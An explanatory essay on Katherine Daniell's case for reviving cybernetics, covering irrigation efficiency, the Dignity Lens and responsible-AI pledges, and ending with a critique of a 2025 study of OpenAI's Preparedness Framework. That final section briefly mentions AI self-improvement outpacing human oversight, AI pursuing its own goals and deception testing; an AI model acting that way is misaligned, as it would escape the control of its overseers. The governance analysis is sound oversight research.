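# Katherine Daniell on cybernetics as a framework for stewarding AI systems

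## Daniell's argument for reviving cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of how systems, living or mechanical, steer themselves through communication and feedback. It flourished in the 1940s and 1950s, lost ground to artificial intelligence (AI) research in the 1960s, and survives today mostly inside other subjects. Katherine Daniell, an engineer and policy scholar at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, wants to revive it. She argues that AI always works as part of a larger system of people, machines, institutions and environments, so stewardship of AI must cover that system as well as the software. Stewardship here means continuing responsibility for AI's design, use, correction and retirement.

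According to ANU, Daniell studied civil engineering and arts at Adelaide, took a doctorate from ANU and the French institute AgroParisTech, and worked in ANU's policy centres and on water governance in Europe and the Asia-Pacific before turning to AI. Her ANU School of Cybernetics staff profile, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, lists her as first convenor of the Master of Applied Cybernetics, from 2019 to 2022. The John Monash Foundation's podcast introduction, *Episode 70 Professor Katherine Daniell*, credits her with setting up that degree in five weeks. She became director of the School of Cybernetics on 25 March 2024 for a two-year term, according to the school's *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024). That term ended in March 2026, but she still appears to be director, since the school called her that in a news item on 4 September 2026.

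### What cybernetics is

The name "cybernetics" comes from the Greek *kybernētēs*, the person who steers a ship. The French physicist André-Marie Ampère borrowed it in 1834 for the art of governing, as the philosopher Yuk Hui notes in the introduction to *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024). The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the word its modern sense in his 1948 book, whose subtitle defined it as control and communication in the animal and the machine. Wiener had worked on predicting the paths of bombers during the Second World War. The Menzies Foundation's *Why Cybernetics?* traces the field to his conclusion from that work that the same principles of goal-directed adjustment apply to people and to machines.

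A household thermostat illustrates those principles. It measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. It keeps measuring as the room warms, and turns the heating off once the room reaches the set temperature. This is feedback, in which the result of each action influences the next. The thermostat's feedback is negative because it shrinks the error. Positive feedback enlarges whatever it acts on, as in an example Hui takes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, of a drinker for whom each glass becomes the excuse for another.

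A thermostat can also fail while working exactly as its maker intended. If it is mounted beside a sunny window, it will keep the rest of the house cold. Explaining this failure requires looking outside the device, at the sun, the window and the person who chose the spot. Second-order cybernetics, which Heinz von Foerster and others developed after the first generation, includes the observer or designer in the system under study. People using this approach ask who chose 20 degrees, who pays for the gas, and why the analyst drew the system boundary (the line between the system and its surroundings) around one room.

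Wiener's contemporaries worked out the early ideas of cybernetics at the Macy conferences, which brought mathematicians, anthropologists, psychologists and others to New York between 1946 and 1953. In 1956 a summer project at Dartmouth College launched a rival programme called "artificial intelligence", which aimed to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The Open University's *Conclusion*, a teaching text whose author worked in AI in the 1980s, offers four possible reasons why AI prevailed. Cybernetics spread over too many disciplines for the research system of the day. Its researchers sought understanding, while AI researchers promised working programs. The computers of the time may have been too weak for cybernetics. Funding was also short, and Seymour Papert, who published a damaging critique of early neural networks with Marvin Minsky in 1969, later admitted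 that competition for money had been part of the motive.

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, the half of cybernetics that has been revived. The Canberra school wants to recover the other half, the study of whole systems of people, machines and environments.

### From the 3A Institute to the School

Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist, founded the ANU School of Cybernetics, not Daniell. Bell had also directed its predecessor, the 3A Institute, which ANU set up in 2017 to create a new branch of engineering for AI and cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. The institute became the School in 2021, with Bell as its first director. She left in January 2024 to become ANU's vice-chancellor and resigned from that job in September 2025. According to *Genevieve Bell relents*, a report in the news outlet InnovationAus, she planned to return to the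 School as a professor after a period of leave.

Bell (2020) had also made the historical case before Daniell, arguing in *Why we need a cybernetic future* that the field lost three ideas when it moved from cybernetics to AI: dynamic systems that include people and ecology, feedback, and critical inquiry into the world one is building. She quoted Mary Catherine Bateson, the daughter of two Macy participants, who thought society had chosen "marketable gadgets in preference to a deeper understanding of the world".

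### The argument in four steps

Put together from what the two of them have said, the case for revival runs as follows.

1. AI acts within social and ecological systems, so its effects depend on more than its code.

2. The specialists who build and regulate AI each see one part of those systems.

3. Many harms arise from interactions between the parts.

4. So the world needs a discipline whose subject is the interactions, and cybernetics is a ready candidate.

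Daniell states the first step explicitly. Her fullest short statement of it is in ANU's *What is Cybernetics?* (2022), an explainer that Lauren Pay wrote for the School's official launch. Daniell says there that cybernetics lets people think about "the interplay between technology, society and the environment", through processes such as feedback and communication. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *The new cybernetics* goes further and replaces the term "AI" with cyber-physical systems, such as drones, autonomous vehicles and city infrastructure. That choice made the first step easy to accept, because a driverless car clearly acts in a street. A chatbot fits the definition less well, unless it is connected to tools that let it act.

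Bell supplied the second step of the argument. She described lawyers trying to regulate technologies they do not understand, programmers unsure how a machine will act on their algorithm's output, and vehicle engineers who know little about the social and political context of transport. She said she was writing about AI built into many ordinary machines, not about general intelligence or a singularity. Daniell makes a milder version of the argument, saying that cybernetics allows big challenges to be navigated "collectively not separately".

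For the third step, Daniell points to energy and water systems designed for efficiency. She says that poorly designed ones can unintentionally harm people's mental health and leave them less able or willing to make good decisions for the planet. She does not explain how, but one possible example is an electricity tariff that rewards night-time use. It suits a household that can run its machines at midnight but penalises one that has to heat a sickroom all day. Neither the meter nor the household is at fault, so an engineer who tested only the meter would miss the problem.

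Daniell also suggests that if an AI system shows racist or sexist tendencies, the fault may not be the AI's own. The characteristics may be "embedded in the historical record" of a society that built the system and still interacts with it. That continuing interaction matters most. Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on its past decisions. The model reproduces the firm's old preferences, the firm hires accordingly, and the new hires become the next round of training data. This is positive feedback in the sense of Bateson's drinker, and cleaning the data once interrupts it at only one point. Still, Daniell's contrast between the AI and society is too sharp if taken literally. A model that has learned a prejudice will apply it regardless of where it came from, and engineers can measure and reduce it in the model. Her remark is a good reason to examine the firm in addition to testing the model.

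The fourth step is the weak one. The first three imply that somebody should study interactions, but not that this work needs its own discipline, because systems engineers, safety engineers and scholars of science and technology already do some of it. The 2022 explainer contains no case in which cybernetic analysis revealed a harm that those people had missed.

### "Our first cyberneticists"

Daniell also traces the field back to long before Wiener. In the explainer, she calls Indigenous Australians "our first cyberneticists" because they have always thought through many-sided approaches, and she cites the stone fish traps at Brewarrina and Budj Bim as examples.

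Daniell and Moggridge (2024), in *Indigenous Water Engineering and Aquaculture Systems in Australia*, describe how the traps work. At Budj Bim in Victoria, the Gunditjmara people built channels and traps from volcanic basalt and added woven baskets to catch eels. Carbon dating shows that the system is at least 6,600 years old. Baiame's Ngunnhu is a large network of rock weirs in the Barwon River at Brewarrina, New South Wales. A Ngemba community source says it is over 40,000 years old, though that figure is a belief and not a measurement. People fish there when the river is low or moderate. The walls withstand high flows and are repaired when the water is low. Many Aboriginal groups share the site, and ceremony and agreements between them govern its upkeep. Colonial authorities later altered the traps to let paddle steamers through and built irrigation weirs that changed the flow and blocked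 the fish.

This arrangement involves feedback, since people judge when to fish and when to rebuild from the state of the river. The rules about sharing are as much a part of the technology as the rocks. The traps therefore show that people can run engineering, ecology and governance as one system for a very long time. It doesn't necessarily follow that the builders were cyberneticists. Applying a word from 1948 adds nothing to what the Gunditjmara knew, and it risks presenting their practice as an early stage of someone else's science. Daniell avoids this in her later wording in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *6 months in the Director's chair* (2024), where she speaks of Indigenous knowledges that "echo and support cybernetic practices". This claims a resemblance, which is easier to defend.

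### Did the field dissolve for good reason?

The American statistician Cosma Shalizi argued against cybernetics in *Cybernetics*, an entry in his online notebooks that dates from the 1990s. He wrote that a lot of good science was done under that name, but "it just doesn't seem to hold together". He argued that if cybernetics is the general study of abstract machines, it is the same thing as the mathematics of dynamics or the theory of computation, which already exist. If it is the narrower science of communication and control, it lacks a single subject, because the mechanisms of control differ between animals, machines and societies. The three share only very general requirements, such as feedback and a channel for information, which the individual sciences had long since absorbed. He added that animals even manage some control without feedback.

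Defenders usually answer that the word fell out of use because the field succeeded in so many areas. The Menzies Foundation, which published a paper on leadership with ANU, makes this argument. Hui suggests that cybernetics may have become like air, which people ignore as long as they can breathe. This explains why the word vanished, but defenders who give this answer concede most of what Shalizi said, because nobody needs a school of cybernetics if everyone already uses it.

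Shalizi himself gave a better answer in August 2021, when he returned to the entry and called it "a little harsh". He had assumed that people had absorbed ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel wherever those ideas were useful, and he now thought this "overly optimistic". If he is right, these ideas still need to be taught. Plenty of organisations install automated systems that give the people affected no way to report that something has gone wrong, and a graduate who knows to ask about that would be useful to them.

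That reply justifies cybernetics as something to teach and practise, but not as a unified science. Shalizi's point about mechanisms still stands, and he left the burden of proof with the optimists. Daniell's School is largely a teaching venture, though, and the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) reports that its master's degree passed a review and was accredited for five more years.

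### Does the word exclude anything?

In the explainer, Daniell lists telegraphy, steam engines and Aboriginal fish traps alongside AI as subjects for cybernetics. Pay describes the field even more broadly, as the study of technology's effects on people and the natural world, intended or not. That description would also fit almost any impact assessment. A reader might wonder what advice could apply to both a fish trap and a language model.

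A method can apply to many subjects without being flawed. Statistics is useful for studying both crop yields and galaxies because statisticians ask narrow questions about each. Cybernetics applies to a steam engine because the engine's governor, like a thermostat, uses feedback. The governor's spinning weights rise as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. A reply to the objection that cybernetics is too broad therefore needs a set of questions narrow enough to be useful.

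The 3A Institute wrote a list of questions under six themes: autonomy, agency, assurance, interfaces, indicators and intent. The questions include what the override system is and who has access to it, how the choice of metrics might change what the system is for, and whom the system serves. A city that asked these questions while automating its traffic lights would quickly discover that somebody had chosen to count cars and not waiting pedestrians. It would still have to work out what to do next, because the list contains no thresholds and no way to rank the answers when speeding up buses leaves pedestrians waiting.

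Narrower definitions of cybernetics exist, but they exclude some machines. In *Andy Pickering*, an interview for The Santiago Boys, the historian Andrew Pickering grants that the word "can mean many things to different people". He adopts the definition of the British management theorist Stafford Beer, for whom cybernetics was the science of exceedingly complex systems, which excludes the thermostat. Daniell also uses the word in a strict sense. In the opening chapter of Hassenforder and Ferrand's *Transformative Participation for Socio-Ecological Sustainability* (2024), she lists fifteen families of participatory method and calls only one "cybernetic", a kind of immersive art. She then calls a French planning toolkit "particularly cybernetic" because it helps groups design the process by which they will decide, so the method applies to itself. This is second-order cybernetics, which excludes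 the steam engine, among other things.

Daniell uses the word "cybernetics" in two senses. The loose sense is a good introduction but gives little guidance. An analyst can use the strict sense, together with the institute's questions, to decide where to look. By 2024 she was describing a shift at the School from explaining what cybernetics is to working out how to use it. Only worked cases can show whether asking these questions reveals faults that an ordinary engineering review would miss, and many of Daniell's cases concern water.

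## The approach applied to water systems and organisations

Daniell and her colleagues have built several tools for applying cybernetics to particular technologies. The most general is a set of three "lenses", each a different way of drawing the system boundary. *Cybernetic Lenses for Designing and Living in a Complex World* (Andres, Zafiroglu and colleagues, 2022) describes them in a plan for a half-day workshop at an Australian conference on human-computer interaction. Daniell was one of the workshop's ten organisers.

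### Three lenses

The workshop organisers use the term "observed systems" for machines that an analyst studies from outside. The analyst draws a closed boundary around the machine, sets its goal and watches how it regulates itself. Their example is a three-wheeled robot "tortoise" that keeps sensing where the light is and turning towards it.

The idea of "observing systems", which include the observer, applies second-order cybernetics to design. One example is an electric bicycle that reads traffic-light data and adjusts its motor to help the rider reach the lights on green. The rider and the bicycle react to each other, so nobody can explain the ride by studying either one alone.

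"Mutually observing systems" watch and adjust to one another, as a singer does with an orchestra and an audience. Andres and colleagues mention buildings that change to suit their occupants, who adapt in turn, and robots that let people take part in a funeral from a distance. Observing and mutually observing systems aren't sharply distinct, since the cyclist and the bicycle already respond to each other. The distinction is useful because mutually observing systems involve a wider society, with several parties who have their own purposes.

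The organisers expected 15 to 25 participants, who would spend ten minutes applying the lenses to each of two case studies, one on everyday objects and one on transport networks. Their paper is a plan, so it has no results.

### A worked example: irrigation

Irrigation is a good test of what the lenses add. The farm in this example is hypothetical, and the workshop paper contains no discussion of irrigation.

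A farm diverts 10 units of water from a river. Its crops use 6 units, and the other 4 return to the river as runoff or by seeping through the soil. The farmer then installs a smart controller, which reads soil sensors and opens the valves only when the crops need water. The farm now diverts 8 units, of which the crops still use 6 and 2 return to the river. Later the farmer goes back to diverting 10 units and waters more land.

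| | Diverted | Used by crops | Returned to river | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controller | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Controller, same land | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Controller, more land | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 75% |

Efficiency here means what farmers mean by it. Atlas of Science's *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency* defines it as the water crops beneficially consume divided by the water the farm withdraws or receives.

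An analyst who treats the farm as an observed system draws the boundary around the controller, the valves and the field. The controller's goal is to keep the soil moist with as little water as possible, and it succeeds, cutting diversions by a fifth and raising efficiency from 60% to 75%. However, the river still loses 6 units, so if 20 units reach the farm's intake, 14 remain below the farm with or without the controller. Only the stretch between the intake and the point where water returns to the river gains any flow.

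Treated as an observing system, the farm includes the farmer, who watches the controller and changes plans in response. The farmer has 2 units to spare and permission to divert 10, so it makes sense to plant more land. The river's loss then rises to 7.5 units, a quarter more than before the farm had smart technology, and only 12.5 units remain downstream. The system also includes the designer, who decides what the display shows. If it reports efficiency, the farmer can see the spare water but not the missing return flow.

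An analyst studying mutually observing systems also looks at the neighbours and the water agency. Suppose the first farmer never expands. The agency sees the farm diverting only 8 units, records a saving of 2, and grants those 2 to a neighbour with the same kind of controller. The neighbour's crops use 1.5 of them. The river again loses 7.5 units in total, although everyone acted sensibly on the figures they had.

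Real irrigation often works this way. In *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, Grafton, Williams and colleagues (2018) wrote that "substantial scientific evidence" has long shown that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to the public. The Australian Water Association's *Research shows irrigation efficiency projects actually lead to more water use* gives three ways farms end up consuming more: existing crops take up more water, farmers switch to thirstier crops, or they irrigate more land. This matters because irrigation accounts for about 70% of the water people extract worldwide.

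There are exceptions, because the example depends on somebody being able to reuse the water that returns. If the farm's 4 units had drained into salty groundwater, cutting the diversion to 8 would have been a real saving.

Grafton and colleagues recommend measures including careful water accounting, a cap on extractions, and more attention to irrigators' incentives. In the example, a cap of 10 units would change nothing, because the farmer expands without exceeding it. A cap of 8 would hold the river's loss at 6, as long as the agency did not give the difference to someone else.

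This is strong evidence for Daniell's view that people should judge a technology by its effects on a larger system, but much weaker evidence that they need cybernetics to do so. Grafton and colleagues used water accounting and the study of incentives to describe the paradox four years before the workshop. A designer using the lenses might think to ask who else depends on the runoff, but would have to measure the water to find out.

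### The review of smart water systems

*Cyber-physical systems in water management and governance* (Alexandra, Daniell and colleagues, 2023) reviews recent uses of these systems in rural, urban and coastal settings. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *New water governance research sheds light on the need for cybernetic approaches*, these uses include smart meters, leak detection, flood prevention at dams, and the prediction of algal blooms. Smart irrigation systems combine data from drones, satellites and farm sensors to schedule watering by crop, soil and weather.

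The reviewers then looked at how these technologies connect to people, policy and ecosystems. They concluded that researchers and designers need to account for social and ecological factors in the systems, including what social data a system requires, how users experience it, whether people find it acceptable, and what political and environmental effects it has. The School says there has long been too little research on the risks that smart technologies pose to environmental sustainability.

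Daniell's own comments on the review raise a concern similar to the irrigation paradox. She asked whether a system's gains improve outcomes for a whole river basin or the world, as well as for a farm or agency. She also wanted people to count the energy, water and raw materials that the technology consumes. She objected to treating smart systems as inevitable, asking instead "which cyber-physical systems do we want and why?" People could then decide to resist a system as well as improve it.

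Social scientists working separately have reached a similar view, which makes the criticism more credible. Hoolohan, Amankwaa and colleagues found in *Resocializing digital water transformations* that people often write about digital water technology as if it were inevitable and good for everyone, and neglect its social and political sides.

A literature review can show what researchers have studied and what they have left out, but it can show that a controller designed on the reviewers' advice would leave more water in a river than an ordinary one only if somebody has built both and measured the difference. Published studies may also be skewed towards successes, since a water company has little reason to write up a sensor network that it abandoned.

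Fieldwork could fill some of that gap. Daniell, Joseph Guillaume and Hannah Feldman have worked with Murrumbidgee Irrigation, a water supplier that has been modernising its network since 2009. The Australian Water Association's *Water futures research program hones in on responsible digitisation in irrigation* describes this as a case study of the social responsibility of digital agriculture. The issues include whether people trust the data and what others might do with it. For example, a farmer may accept that a water meter is right but still worry about who will see the readings.

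### Advice for boards

Daniell gives company leaders similar advice about AI. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025), she said the School runs short courses that teach executives to approach AI as a system and "unpack it". Executives used to start the courses by drawing an AI expert, and many drew a man with a briefcase, spreadsheets and graphs. They soon realised that lawyers, engineers, artists and content creators are all experts in some part of an AI system, and that these people are spread across the organisation and its partners.

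Daniell wants leaders to find out where their data goes, where the computing happens, and what values and biases their AI products contain. She also wants them to know how much energy, water and human labour the systems use. She says boards have a duty to check AI's risks to the organisation, and that some of the biggest gaps in understanding are among board members.

Daniell suggests bringing together different kinds of experts to work through scenarios such as a cyberattack, another pandemic, extreme weather or damage to the firm's reputation. For each one, they consider the effects on the AI systems, the physical infrastructure and people's health. Staff then train to respond. She accepts that this will not remove every risk.

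The board of a hospital that buys software to write up consultations could apply this advice by asking where the recordings go, who corrects the transcripts and what doctors would do if the service failed. A heatwave is a particularly useful scenario because it could shut down the data centre and fill the emergency department on the same day.

The advice is sensible, but Daniell supports it with experience rather than results. She also says the organisations most open to new ways of thinking are often those that have already made mistakes and lost their reputation. This makes the courses hard to evaluate, because a company that has just been through a scandal has plenty of reasons to improve whether or not its executives take a course.

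### Data centres and the limits of efficiency

Daniell had applied the same thinking to AI's physical footprint a year earlier, at the World Economic Forum's June 2024 meeting in Dalian, China. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetics at the World Economic Forum 'Summer Davos'* (2024) quotes her as expecting new data centres to go "in prime agricultural land" and need a lot of water and energy. She hoped new cooling technologies would help. She also said startup founders could make very small adjustments, for example to their algorithms, that "can make a really big difference to the overall situation".

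The irrigation example is a reason to doubt that last claim. Suppose a founder halves the energy needed to answer each query, and the service becomes so cheap that people make three times as many queries. Total energy use then rises by half. Small changes to an algorithm can save energy, but to know whether they have, a board needs to look at total use as well as use per query. Daniell's approach to water would lead it to ask for both figures.

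### Teaching people to see systems

Much of the ANU School of Cybernetics' advice to organisations is about who should be involved. Its white paper *Re/defining Leadership in the 21st century*, supported by the Menzies Foundation, bases part of this advice on the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. For example, a thermostat that can only switch on the heating has no response to a room that is too hot. The white paper concludes from this law that organisations need a diversity of voices.

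This conclusion goes beyond the law, which is about how many different responses are available. A board with twelve members from twelve professions still has very little variety, in Ashby's sense, if it can only approve or reject a purchase. Diverse members may notice more problems, but they also need more options for dealing with them.

The School's master's degree is its most intensive attempt to teach these skills. Menzies Foundation's *Transformative leadership education* describes a one-year, full-time, in-person course with 10 to 20 students and about six main teachers. Students write Python, build devices from new and reclaimed materials, analyse systems from several perspectives and imagine possible futures. Staff set tasks that deliberately create "productive discomfort" between people with different values and ways of working.

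After the first three intakes, the staff reported that the course had led to "deep personal learning and change". They were judging their own students, and personal change doesn't show that graduates build safer systems. A stronger test would look at what graduates did in their jobs. One graduate's later work can be examined more closely.

### The Dignity Lens

Lorenn Ruster took the master's degree and then a PhD at the School, with Daniell on her supervisory panel. She began in 2021 by working with Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact to study government documents on AI ethics from Australia, Canada and the UK (Ruster, *The ethics of automated classification*, 2022). Drawing on Donna Hicks's ten essential elements of dignity, they found that governments concentrated on protecting people from violations of dignity and did less to promote it (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Looking at government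 AI Ethics instruments through a dignity lens*, 2021).

Ruster and Snow turned this work into the Dignity Lens, a tool for reviewing the decisions behind a technology. It is separate from the three lenses of the 2022 workshop. Reviewers match each decision to Hicks's elements and note whether it protects dignity, promotes it or does both. Ruster later added the stages of AI development, so a team can see where in the process it has paid little attention to dignity.

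She first tested the approach on an AI system in a 2022 review of CLASSIEfier, which sorts grant records by sector, location and beneficiary. It was built for SmartyGrants' database of more than 1.5 million grants. SmartyGrants, part of the Australian social enterprise Our Community, lists some of the decisions under review in *The ethics of automated classification*: how to keep grant data confidential, how accurate the model had to be, how to reduce bias, and how far to involve the owners of the data.

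The team had already made these decisions, so the review could only affect later versions. Paola Oliva-Altamirano, who led the work on CLASSIEfier, said that using the tool from the start would have saved time. She also learned to ask whose dignity was at stake, since the user, the data's owner, the developer and the people described in the data have different interests. For example, a charity might want the label "homelessness" on its grant to attract donors, while the people it houses would rather avoid it, and even a perfectly accurate model would not resolve that disagreement.

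In *The Dignity Lens*, Ruster, Oliva-Altamirano and Daniell (2025) describe how the tool developed through research in three organisational contexts and examine its use in the most recent one in depth. They used design science, a method in which researchers build a tool, try it in practice and revise it. They report that the organisation has begun to make the tool part of its everyday work and has benefited from doing so. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026), the data science team has a wiki page for the tool and adds reviews to its task-tracking software so they come up throughout a product's development. One data scientist used a review to work out how to involve stakeholders more meaningfully in the next version.

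In a more significant change, staff now have permission to delay a tool's release if necessary, Schulz (2026) reports in *SmartyGrants a case study in keeping AI tools human*. In Ashby's terms, this gives the team a response it lacked before. Schulz gives no example of a delay, so it is unclear whether anyone has used the permission.

Ruster created the tool and Oliva-Altamirano leads the team that uses it, so both have a stake in the benefits they report. This is normal in design science, where researchers need to work closely with users. The arrangement has produced a tool that busy people have kept using for years, but it is a poor way to find out whether grant applicants are better off.

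Rueda and colleagues argue that dignity is too complex and ambiguous a concept for AI ethics, and that people use it in biased ways. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, accept many of these points but reply that it is not hard to use the term more precisely. Hicks's ten elements make it more precise, but they do not settle what a team should do when a decision promotes one group's dignity at the expense of another's.

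### Pledges and evidence

The Dignity Lens is only useful to an organisation that has already chosen dignity as a value. In *How to Operationalize Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Ruster and Daniell (2025) examine an earlier stage, when two organisations were deciding what to commit to. They identify a five-phase process for writing responsible AI pledges and making them part of the organisation's routine, with activities and documents for each phase.

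Ruster has described this kind of work at one startup of three or four people. The founders were afraid of making promises they would not know how to keep. Over about 18 months, she helped them use thought experiments to decide which promises were realistic for a firm of their size and funding. They then had to figure out how to keep those promises in their daily work.

A pledge works rather like the temperature setting on a thermostat. It gives the organisation a goal, and regular reviews show how far its behaviour has drifted from that goal. But the organisation usually does the measuring itself, so a startup can sincerely report that it is keeping its promises even though its customers, whom it hasn't asked, would disagree.

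Ruster and Daniell report evidence that the process was effective. Because both organisations used it, their experience can show that it is workable, but not that it leads to better AI than another method would. In the wider research, described in *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster worked with five organisations that were already committed to acting responsibly. She has said that her research concerns firms whose products are not high-risk, so it excludes medical devices and biometrics. A reluctant company with a dangerous product would be a much harder case. Ruster also used four theories besides cybernetics, so even a clear success would not show how much cybernetics contributed.

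None of this work, on water or on organisations, has yet shown better outcomes than a comparison group. A fairly cheap experiment would give several teams the same AI design to review, with half using the Dignity Lens and half spending the same time on an ordinary risk checklist. Independent reviewers, including people the system affects, would then judge which teams had found more of the serious faults. Irrigation would be easier to test because the outcome is a volume of water. Researchers could compare water consumption in districts that adopt smart controllers with a lower cap on extractions and districts that adopt them without one.

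## What her co-authored study found in OpenAI's safety policy

The startups that Ruster helped to write pledges were small, and their products were not high-risk. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also publishes promises about its own conduct, but with much more at stake. Its Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In September 2025, Daniell, Ruster and four other researchers examined which risks the policy covers and what it commits anyone at OpenAI to do, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025).

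Daniell is the third of six authors, so the conclusions are not hers alone. The authors use affordance theory, which began in ecological psychology, and do not present the study as cybernetics. An affordance is what an object or document makes possible, easy, hard or impossible for a given person in given circumstances.

### How the method works

The study covers the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which concerns only "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tests its models for three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during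 development.

Coggins and colleagues first compared this coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from academic literature and research reports. Its compilers sorted the risks into seven domains and 24 narrower categories, from unfair discrimination to AI welfare. For each category, Coggins's team noted whether OpenAI's policy calls for evaluation, for research or for neither.

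The team then coded individual clauses with the Mechanisms and Conditions model, which Jenny Davis, one of the six authors, had helped develop. The model uses six verbs to describe how much freedom a document leaves its readers. A document *requests* an action if people can still decline, and *demands* it if they can't. It can *encourage*, *discourage* or *refuse* something a person might want to do, or simply *allow* it.

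The coding covers three parties: the chief executive or a designee, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards. One clause lets the chief executive approve or reject the group's recommendations, with the board committee overseeing the decision. The team coded this as *allowing* the chief executive to reject safety advice and *requesting* that he account for it to the committee.

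### How much the policy covers

| Code | Number of categories | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | 0 | None |
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; governance failure; dangerous AI capabilities |
| Requests some research | 3 | Competitive dynamics; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
| Allows evaluation | 18 | All the rest, including discrimination, privacy, fraud, overreliance and environmental harm |

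OpenAI's three kinds of capability map unevenly onto the three categories with some evaluation. Cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities both fall under cyberattacks and weapons. Self-improvement falls under two categories, because an AI that speeds up AI research has a dangerous capability and could also advance faster than people can oversee it. Coverage within a category is also partial, as the weapons tests leave out lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives.

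Coggins and colleagues call this "a small minority of AI risks". The count is right, but it gives a pandemic the same weight as a model that works less well for some groups of users. The framework is also only one of OpenAI's safety policies. The researchers acknowledge that when OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models, it looked at fairness, hallucinations and deception, among other things. So OpenAI doesn't ignore the 18 kinds of risk for which this framework has no specific safeguard guidelines.

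The team's criticism of how OpenAI chose its priorities is stronger. To qualify for regular testing, a risk must be measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Coggins and colleagues point out that a capability can cause severe harm without meeting those criteria. AI-assisted fraud that slowly drained people's savings could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still not qualify, because fraud is old and the losses are gradual.

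### Can a voluntary policy demand anything?

The finding that the policy demands nothing rests partly on its being "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording, and neither could a statute, which is also only text until courts and inspectors act on it. The finding reveals little about this policy if every document would get the same result.

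The team does not apply the standard consistently. In the model, *demand* and *refuse* are the strongest verbs because nobody can work around them. Yet the team codes one clause as *refusing* to let the advisory group block the chief executive. If a clause in a PDF can be coded as refusing, one can also be coded as demanding. A defender could reply that the refusal is real because the chief executive has power over the group with or without the PDF. That is reasonable, but it means that a clause is as strong as whoever backs it, and a board has power over a chief executive.

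The coding tables also omit the policy's strictest language. They quote about ten passages, most about who decides what. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that models above the High threshold are "required" to have robust safeguards before deployment. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, the policy says to "halt further development". These look like demands. Perhaps the team thinks the chief executive's final say cancels them, but it should have coded them and made that argument.

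*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, gives a better reason for discounting the strict clauses. It argues that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risks but decides for itself what is sufficient, and stronger verbs would not change that.

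### The chief executive and the board

The findings about the chief executive are the best supported because the policy's wording on these points is plain. The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members and its chair, decides what resources the policy gets, makes the final decision on every release, and may decide without the group. A voluntary policy could, for example, let the group delay a release, as SmartyGrants' staff now can.

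The main check is that the board "may reverse a decision" or mandate a different course. The team codes this as *requesting* safety interventions, though "may" fits *allowing* better. Under the other half of Davis's model, people can act only if they know about an option, are able to use it, and have the standing to do so. OpenAI promises the board committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports, but no clause requires a release to wait for the committee's review. The board's standing is also doubtful, since it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and he was back within days. Its power therefore deserves some weight as a last resort in a crisis, but very little as a check on ordinary releases.

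Coggins and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that Altman co-leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, but Altman left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

### "Medium" capabilities and reckless rivals

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped both in 2025, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the policy *encourages* OpenAI to deploy models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. They point out that OpenAI had already released o1 after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion.

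*Allows* would be more accurate than *encourages*, because the o1 example shows that OpenAI could already release such models before it dropped the label. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier rule was to release nothing above "medium risk". A different clause does provide some encouragement, because it spares developers extra work by letting the advisory group recommend no further action when a model stays below High.

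The finding also depends on the meaning of Medium, which the team treats as a moderate ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI evidently thought Medium models could not cause such harm, since it wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. The 2025 version made a bigger change by removing persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

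The policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Coggins and colleagues include this in a main finding but give the conditions only in an endnote. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

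The requirement to make an announcement deserves weight because outsiders could check whether OpenAI had met it. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once one dangerous model is available to everyone, a second adds less risk overall, so the condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet just when it is needed. It is also easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. Still, the clause is far from letting OpenAI copy whatever a competitor does.

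### From one policy to self-regulation

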